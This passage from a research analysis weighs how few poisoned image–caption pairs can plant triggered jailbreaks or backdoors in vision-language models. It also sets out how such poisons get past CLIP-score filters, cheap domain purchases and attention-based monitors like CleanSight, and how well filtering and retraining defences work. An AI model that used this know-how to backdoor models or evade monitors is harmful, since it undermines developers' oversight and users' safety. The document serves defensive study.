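where U is the total number of updates. Zhang and colleagues do not give their batch size or number of epochs, so the table tries several plausible values:

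| Experiment | Total updates | Times the model saw a poison | Updates with a poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed patch: 2 epochs, batches of 128 | 316 | 400 | about 230 |
| Successful patch, if 1 epoch, batches of 128 | 23 | 30 | about 17 |
| Successful patch, if 3 epochs, batches of 16 | 563 | 90 | about 84 |
| Successful patch, if 3 epochs, batches of 4 | 2,250 | 90 | about 89 |

The successful attack would have had to train for about eight epochs or more to match the failed one's number of poisoned updates. It probably had fewer, so the number of updates probably doesn't explain its success either. A higher learning rate might have compensated by making each update change the weights more. Developers often use a higher rate when they train only the projector.

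Position looks like the best explanation, because Carlini and Terzis tested it directly. With 75 poisons among 3 million pairs, CLIP's score was 2.5 when the patch was always in the same corner and almost zero when its position in the poisoned images was random. Above about 300 poisons, random placement was much more effective than fixed placement. The patch in *BackdoorVLM* similarly failed with 200 poisons and worked with 1,000. A randomly placed patch seems to need a certain number of examples before a model recognises it.

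The patch's design may also have mattered. In CLIP, a patch 2 pixels wide failed, one 4 pixels wide began to work, and one 16 pixels wide worked better. Repeating the *BackdoorVLM* experiment with the same noise patch in a fixed corner would show how much of the failure was due to position.

### Why the language-model result might carry over

With a frozen vision encoder, a fixed photograph gives the language model as consistent a signal as a rare word does. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 poisoned examples trained the model to comply as reliably in response to a fixed image as to a rare word. A particular photograph, like a rare word, almost never appears in clean data, so adding more clean data should interfere with an image trigger as little as it does with a text trigger.

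Other evidence suggests that the planted association works mainly through the language model. Tao and colleagues got little effect from training only the projector and a strong one from training the language model's middle layers. Zhang and colleagues trained only the projector, but found that the trigger still took effect inside the language model. The trigger's vectors drew attention away from the user's question in the middle layers, and in roughly the last eight layers the planted phrase became more likely than the correct answer. When the researchers forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image, the planted phrase disappeared, even though the trigger was still in the image.

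This doesn't prove that the association has to be stored there, since *BackdoorVLM* also planted a jailbreak by training only the vision encoder. The encoder mattered more for behaviours that depend on what the image shows. An attack that made the model describe the Mona Lisa whatever the picture succeeded 85.6% of the time when only the encoder was trained, and 45.7% when only the language model was. Unsafe compliance doesn't require the model to misperceive anything, so it is probably closer to the text-only case than most image attacks are.

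### Why images might behave differently

An image trigger can be hard to detect, so a model may need some number of poisons to learn to detect it, in addition to the number needed to learn what to do when it appears. Souly and colleagues measured only the second number. If the encoder is frozen, the first number may also stay about the same as the dataset grows, and the total would be higher than theirs but still nearly constant. If developers train the encoder too, clean images could change how it represents the trigger, so we can't assume that the text result applies.

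Image triggers also resemble clean data in a way that rare words don't. A photograph of a beach has much in common with other photographs of beaches, and their ordinary captions may pull the model away from the planted one. The larger the dataset, the closer its nearest match is likely to be. If images varied independently along d directions, the distance to the nearest of n clean images would shrink roughly as

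distance ∝ n^(−1/d)

With d = 20, a hundred times as much data would bring the nearest image only about 21% closer. This suggests that the number of poisons needed would rise slowly rather than in proportion to the data. However, the web isn't a random sample of images, and a popular photograph could appear many times with its normal caption.

The problem is worst when the trigger is an ordinary kind of object, such as a car, because the number of correctly described cars grows with the dataset. The fraction hypothesis is therefore more plausible for this attack than for one that uses a single photograph.

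In the CLIP experiments, clean image–caption data diluted a low dose of poison sooner than the Llama or pretraining experiments would suggest. But this may not carry over to VLMs, because planted behaviours may work differently in them. Zhang and colleagues found that altering the pixels of a triggered image quickly disabled the trigger in a poisoned CLIP model but hardly affected it in a poisoned LLaVA.

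A nearly constant number of poisoned pairs seems likely to suffice when the trigger is a single photograph and the model's encoder is frozen. This is less certain for a patch or pattern, and unlikely for an everyday object. These judgments are inferences from how the models work, and the VLM experiments above neither confirm nor contradict them.

Zhang and colleagues could test whether the count or the fraction of poisons matters by putting 30 poisons among 30,000 examples. Their corner patch worked with 30 poisons, but it failed when poisons made up 0.1% of the data, as they would here. The success rate should be near 100% if the count matters and near 0% if the fraction does. Their questions come from VQAv2, which has about 1.1 million, so they could go on to 300,000 examples without running out of clean data. They would have to keep the number of epochs the same and run each setting several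 times. Repeating the test with harmful requests and a fixed photograph would then show whether the answer also holds for jailbreaks.

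## Can filtering or further training remove so few poisons?

If 20 poisoned examples are enough regardless of dataset size, a defender may have to find 20 examples among millions. The difficulty depends on how many of them the defender must remove to stop the attack.

### How many poisons have to get through?

Tao and colleagues argue that even an excellent filter would not stop ImgTrojan. If a filter catches each poison with a probability of 0.99, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 is

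1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63.4%

and one image can be enough to jailbreak a model. The arithmetic is right, but it describes an attacker who plants 100 images. An attacker who plants only one gets it past the same filter 1% of the time.

Most attacks need more than one survivor. If the filter misses each poison independently with probability q, the chance that at least m of k poisons get through is

1 − Σ_{i<m} C(k, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(k−i)

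where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i poisons out of k. For a filter that misses 1%, this gives:

| Poisons planted | Average number missed | At least 1 missed | At least 5 missed | At least 20 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% | 0.3% | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | practically 100% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 20 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 53% |

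The triggered jailbreak of Llama needed about 20 poisons to work half the time. To get 20 past this filter, an attacker would have to plant about 2,000. ImgTrojan may be an exception because each photograph is its own trigger, so an attacker who planted 100 could try them in turn until one worked.

Real filters make correlated mistakes. If 100 poisons have the same caption and the filter checks only captions, it will pass all of them or none. The chance that at least one gets through then drops from 63.4% to 1%, but the chance that at least 20 get through rises from practically zero to 1%. An attacker who can run the filter in advance has better odds than any of these figures.

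Filters also throw away clean data. Suppose ten of LLaVA-1.5's roughly 665,000 instruction examples are poisoned, and a filter wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The developer would have about 33,000 flagged examples, far too many to check by hand, and would have to discard them all. Losing 5% of the data is often tolerable, so missed poisons are usually the bigger problem.

### How many images can an outsider control?

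Making an attacker plant 100 times as many poisons helps only if that is hard to do. For images on the web, it was cheap. Carlini and colleagues estimated what share of each dataset's images an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on expired domains. The last column converts their shares, which are minimums, into numbers of images:

| Dataset | Release | Share for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
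| CC-3M | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| OBELICS | 2023 | 0.01% | 35,000 |

A filter that caught 99% of 204,000 swapped images would still miss about 2,000. New datasets are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that were cheap to buy.

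One defence against swapped images works regardless of the number of poisons. The publisher of a dataset can list a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and users can reject any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the original study have adopted such checks. But the checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a download made five months after its release, about 175 million images (43%) had changed, and they found no sign of malice in the domains they examined.

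Hashes would not stop ImgTrojan, which relies on planted captions, not swapped images. A developer could limit how much any one contributor supplies, but a limit set as a percentage may be far too high. FineVision has 24 million samples, so a limit of 0.01% would allow 2,400 examples from each contributor.

### Did ImgTrojan get past a real filter?

A common way to clean image–caption data is to use CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and drop pairs below a threshold. Tao and colleagues report that 78.07% of their poisoned pairs passed a threshold of 0.3 and conclude that ImgTrojan evades such filters.

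The pairs they tested were not the ones from their main experiment. In the filter test, the true caption came after the jailbreak prompt, so part of the text still described the picture. Tao and colleagues also trained models on captions of this kind, with 92 poisoned images:

| Text paired with the poisoned images | ASR, role-play prompt | ASR, fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt only | 83.5% | 28.1% |
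| True caption, then jailbreak prompt | 48.6% | 22.0% |
| Jailbreak prompt, then true caption | 17.1% | 3.7% |

The version that mostly passed the filter barely worked. Its success rates are below the original LLaVA's 21.6% baseline compliance, and only the role-play rate is above the 8.8% of the model tuned on clean captions. The paper gives no pass rate for the version that succeeded 83.5% of the time, so the evidence doesn't show that an effective ImgTrojan attack gets past this filter.

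A filter that uses CLIP scores to measure how well captions match images would probably catch the effective version of the attack, because a jailbreak prompt has nothing to do with the photograph it is paired with. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP-score filtering against 19 attacks and found that it caught 36.5% of poisons on average. It caught every poison in a targeted attack that taught CLIP a wrong label, but none in Shadowcast, whose captions fit their pictures.

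The version with the true caption first is more worrying for defenders. It succeeded 48.6% of the time with the role-play prompt, perhaps because the jailbreak prompt then comes immediately before the harmful request. Tao and colleagues don't report a pass rate for this version either. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens and their captions average 230, so a similarity filter would have to score long captions in pieces to detect a jailbreak prompt at the end.

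Tao and colleagues also tried a reward model, which scores how good a text is as an answer. Clean captions scored between −2.55 and 7.73, captions with the role-play prompt between −4.10 and 0.11, and captions with the fictional-character prompt between −2.96 and 1.54. Because the ranges overlap, they conclude that such a model might not detect every poison. But a cut-off just above 1.54 would have removed every poisoned caption, though the ranges alone don't show how much clean data it would also have removed.

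Simpler checks might also work. Both jailbreak prompts came from a public website, so a search for known jailbreak text would find them. A search for duplicates would find 92 copies of the same paragraph, but it would miss a paragraph that appeared only once.

### Filters designed to find poison

TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, looks for poisons by comparing each pair with the rest of the dataset. One of its six measures takes the ten images most similar to a given image and checks whether their captions resemble its caption:

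support = (1/10) × Σ similarity(this caption, caption of a similar image)

A beach photograph captioned with a jailbreak prompt should score very low, since other beach photographs have captions about beaches. Another measure detects phrases that recur across the dataset. TraceGuard ranks all the examples in several ways and searches for a group near the top of several rankings. It doesn't require knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

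Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples. Thirteen of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the filtered data. TraceGuard found every poison in two attacks that used few of them, Shadowcast and VL-Trojan, which also targets VLMs. The published percentages are consistent with about 50 poisons for Shadowcast and 58 for VL-Trojan.

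TraceGuard can still fail when poisons are rare. It missed the poisons from one attack on CLIP, BadCLIP++, at all four rates tested below 5%. Even 1% of a dataset of 10,000 would be 100 examples, many more than some attacks need. The 19 attacks tested did not include ImgTrojan. A lone jailbreak caption should stand out from the captions of similar photographs but would not create a recurring phrase, so it is unclear whether TraceGuard would remove it.

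Removing nearly all the poisons is sometimes not enough. TraceGuard detected 91.3% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. When Li and colleagues removed only those, the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they removed every poison. The detection rates fit a total of 900 poisons, which would mean that the roughly 78 left in the data were enough.

In an experiment on VLMs, however, even more survivors did almost nothing. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, used a small black square to make models answer with a fixed phrase. Their filter, BYE, first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data. It then measures how the model spreads its attention over each training image as it begins its answer:

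H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention on part j of the image. A trigger pulls the attention to one spot, which makes H low. BYE splits the examples into a high group and a low group, discards the low one, and fine-tunes again.

The researchers poisoned 10% of each dataset. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded between 77% and nearly 100% of the time. The numbers of missed poisons below come from the published detection rates:

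| Dataset | Poisons | Missed, LLaVA-1.5 | ASR after filtering | Missed, InternVL2.5 | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 621 | 33 | 0.05% | 13 | 8.97% |
| IconQA | 1,000 | 136 | 0.00% | 90 | 6.87% |
| Flickr30k | 1,000 | 197 | 1.40% | 180 | 12.40% |
| RSVQA | 1,000 | 6 | 0.00% | 2 | 7.18% |

LLaVA almost never gave the planted answer after training on the 197 poisons that BYE missed, although in CleanSight's tests 30 poisons were enough when the trigger was a patch in a fixed corner. The most likely reason is that the 197 were not typical. BYE misses the poisons whose trigger attracts the least attention, and those may also have the least effect on the model. Training a model on 197 poisons chosen at random would test this. Deleting a random 20% of the Flickr30k data, which would leave about 800 poisons, lowered the success rate only from 82.8% to 81.5%.

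The InternVL results are also odd, because the attack success rate stayed around 10% whether BYE missed two poisoned pairs or 180. In these experiments, the number of poisoned pairs left after filtering was a poor guide to the remaining risk.

BYE would probably work poorly against very few poisons. It has to find two distinct groups of examples, and a handful of poisons among 10,000 would hardly form a group. It also relies on the model having learned the trigger in the first round of training. *EntropyScan* was tested on models with a single poisoned photograph, but it detects tampered models rather than tampered examples, so it can't identify which pair to remove.

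Another approach is to leave the poisons in the data and make them harder to learn. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) targets datasets with so few poisons that a training batch contains at most one. It tries to break the link between the trigger and the planted answer by altering blocks of the training images and penalising the model during fine-tuning. A trigger that consists of a whole photograph could be harder to disrupt this way than a small patch.

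### Training the poison away

A developer who has already trained on poisoned data might try to overwrite the poison with more clean data. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned their 92-image models on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data and reported that ImgTrojan mostly survived:

| Test | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt, description first | 83.5% | 20.3% |
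| Role-play prompt, harmful request at once | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Fictional-character prompt, description first | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Fictional-character prompt, harmful request at once | 0.4% | 28.4% |

Attack success held steady or rose after retraining in three of the four tests, but the strongest attack fell to about the level of the original, unpoisoned LLaVA (21.6%). One of the other three, the role-play prompt with an immediate request, was already at that level before retraining, so it had no clear effect for retraining to remove.

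The retraining seems to have made the models similar to the original LLaVA again. Fine-tuning on captions had raised their BLEU captioning score well above the original's 1.87, but after retraining it fell to about 2.4. The retraining probably also restored the original model's tendency to answer harmful requests, which would explain most of the rise from 0.4% to 28.4%.

The 39.6% for the fictional-character prompt is harder to dismiss, since it is 18 points above the original baseline. This prompt worked 69.2% of the time when typed directly into the original LLaVA. A rise would make sense if the retrained model still recited the prompt for some of the photographs and had become as susceptible to it as the original was. The paper doesn't include the right comparison, which would be a model tuned on clean captions and then retrained in the same way. It also doesn't test retraining after poisoning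 with one image, which a model might forget sooner than 92.

Longer training may remove the rest of the poisons' effect. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the jailbreak, regardless of how many poisons the model had seen. It used at least ten times as many examples as Tao and colleagues' retraining.

The decay was much slower in pretraining. Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 1.7 million passages, and the language-switching attack weakened only gradually. In one run, each doubling of the number of clean updates reduced the attack's success by about the same amount. Phrases that resembled the trigger had sometimes switched the model to German, but clean training soon stopped this, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

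Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour work much faster, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Souly and colleagues used 90 or 180 poisons to train GPT-3.5 models to answer in German after a trigger, then fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples sharply reduced the attack's success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced it almost to zero.

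Corrective training may not work as well against jailbreaks. The German corrections taught the model not to answer in German, which is incompatible with the planted behaviour. The natural equivalent for a jailbreak is harmful requests paired with refusals, but the Llama training data already included one refusal for every poison, and the jailbreak still worked. Refusals might be more effective if they came after the poison, as the German corrections did, instead of alongside it, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

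Earlier results on whether backdoors persist are mixed. The jailbreak in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* did not measurably survive later training. But Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

### Catching the trigger in use

A defender can also ignore the training data and watch for the trigger when someone uses the model. CleanSight, by Zhang and colleagues, takes advantage of the fact that triggers draw a VLM's attention away from the user's text and towards the image. It measures

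ratio = attention on the image ÷ attention on the user's text

in three middle layers, separately for each attention head (each layer has several heads, which distribute their attention independently). It then compares these ratios, s, with their average μ and standard deviation σ over 200 clean examples:

d = ‖(s − μ) / σ‖₂

If d is higher than it is for 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the input as suspicious and keeps the later layers from using the parts of the image that receive the most attention. The model can still answer from the rest of the image. The choice of parts matters, because hiding a random 90% of the image left the attacks almost fully effective.

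With 30 poisons among 3,000 training examples, the lowest dose at which the attacks worked, the results were:

| Trigger | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs flagged | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the upper left | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Blended cartoon | 97% | 1% | 87.5% | 2.7% |
| Hidden pattern | 97% | 7% | 57.0% | 2.3% |

CleanSight's detection was about as good as with 1,500 poisons. This is a major advantage over filtering, because CleanSight needs to recognise only the input it is given. An attacker can hide a few pairs in a huge dataset, but has to show the model the trigger for the attack to work. False alarms also do little harm, since a clean image that CleanSight flags loses only some of its detail.

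Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and changed the training objective to keep the attention ratios normal. CleanSight still reduced their success rate to 7.4% or less. These attackers controlled the training procedure, so someone who can only add poisoned pairs should find it even harder to evade the defence.

But the planted behaviour in these tests was always a fixed, harmless phrase. A text trigger, such as a rare word, would not make the model pay unusual attention to the image. CleanSight might also miss ImgTrojan's trigger, an ordinary photograph that the user asks the model to describe, because close attention to the image is normal for that task. CleanSight would have to detect the photograph at that point, because by the time the harmful request arrives, the jailbreak prompt is already in the conversation as text, and hiding parts of the image would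 not remove it.
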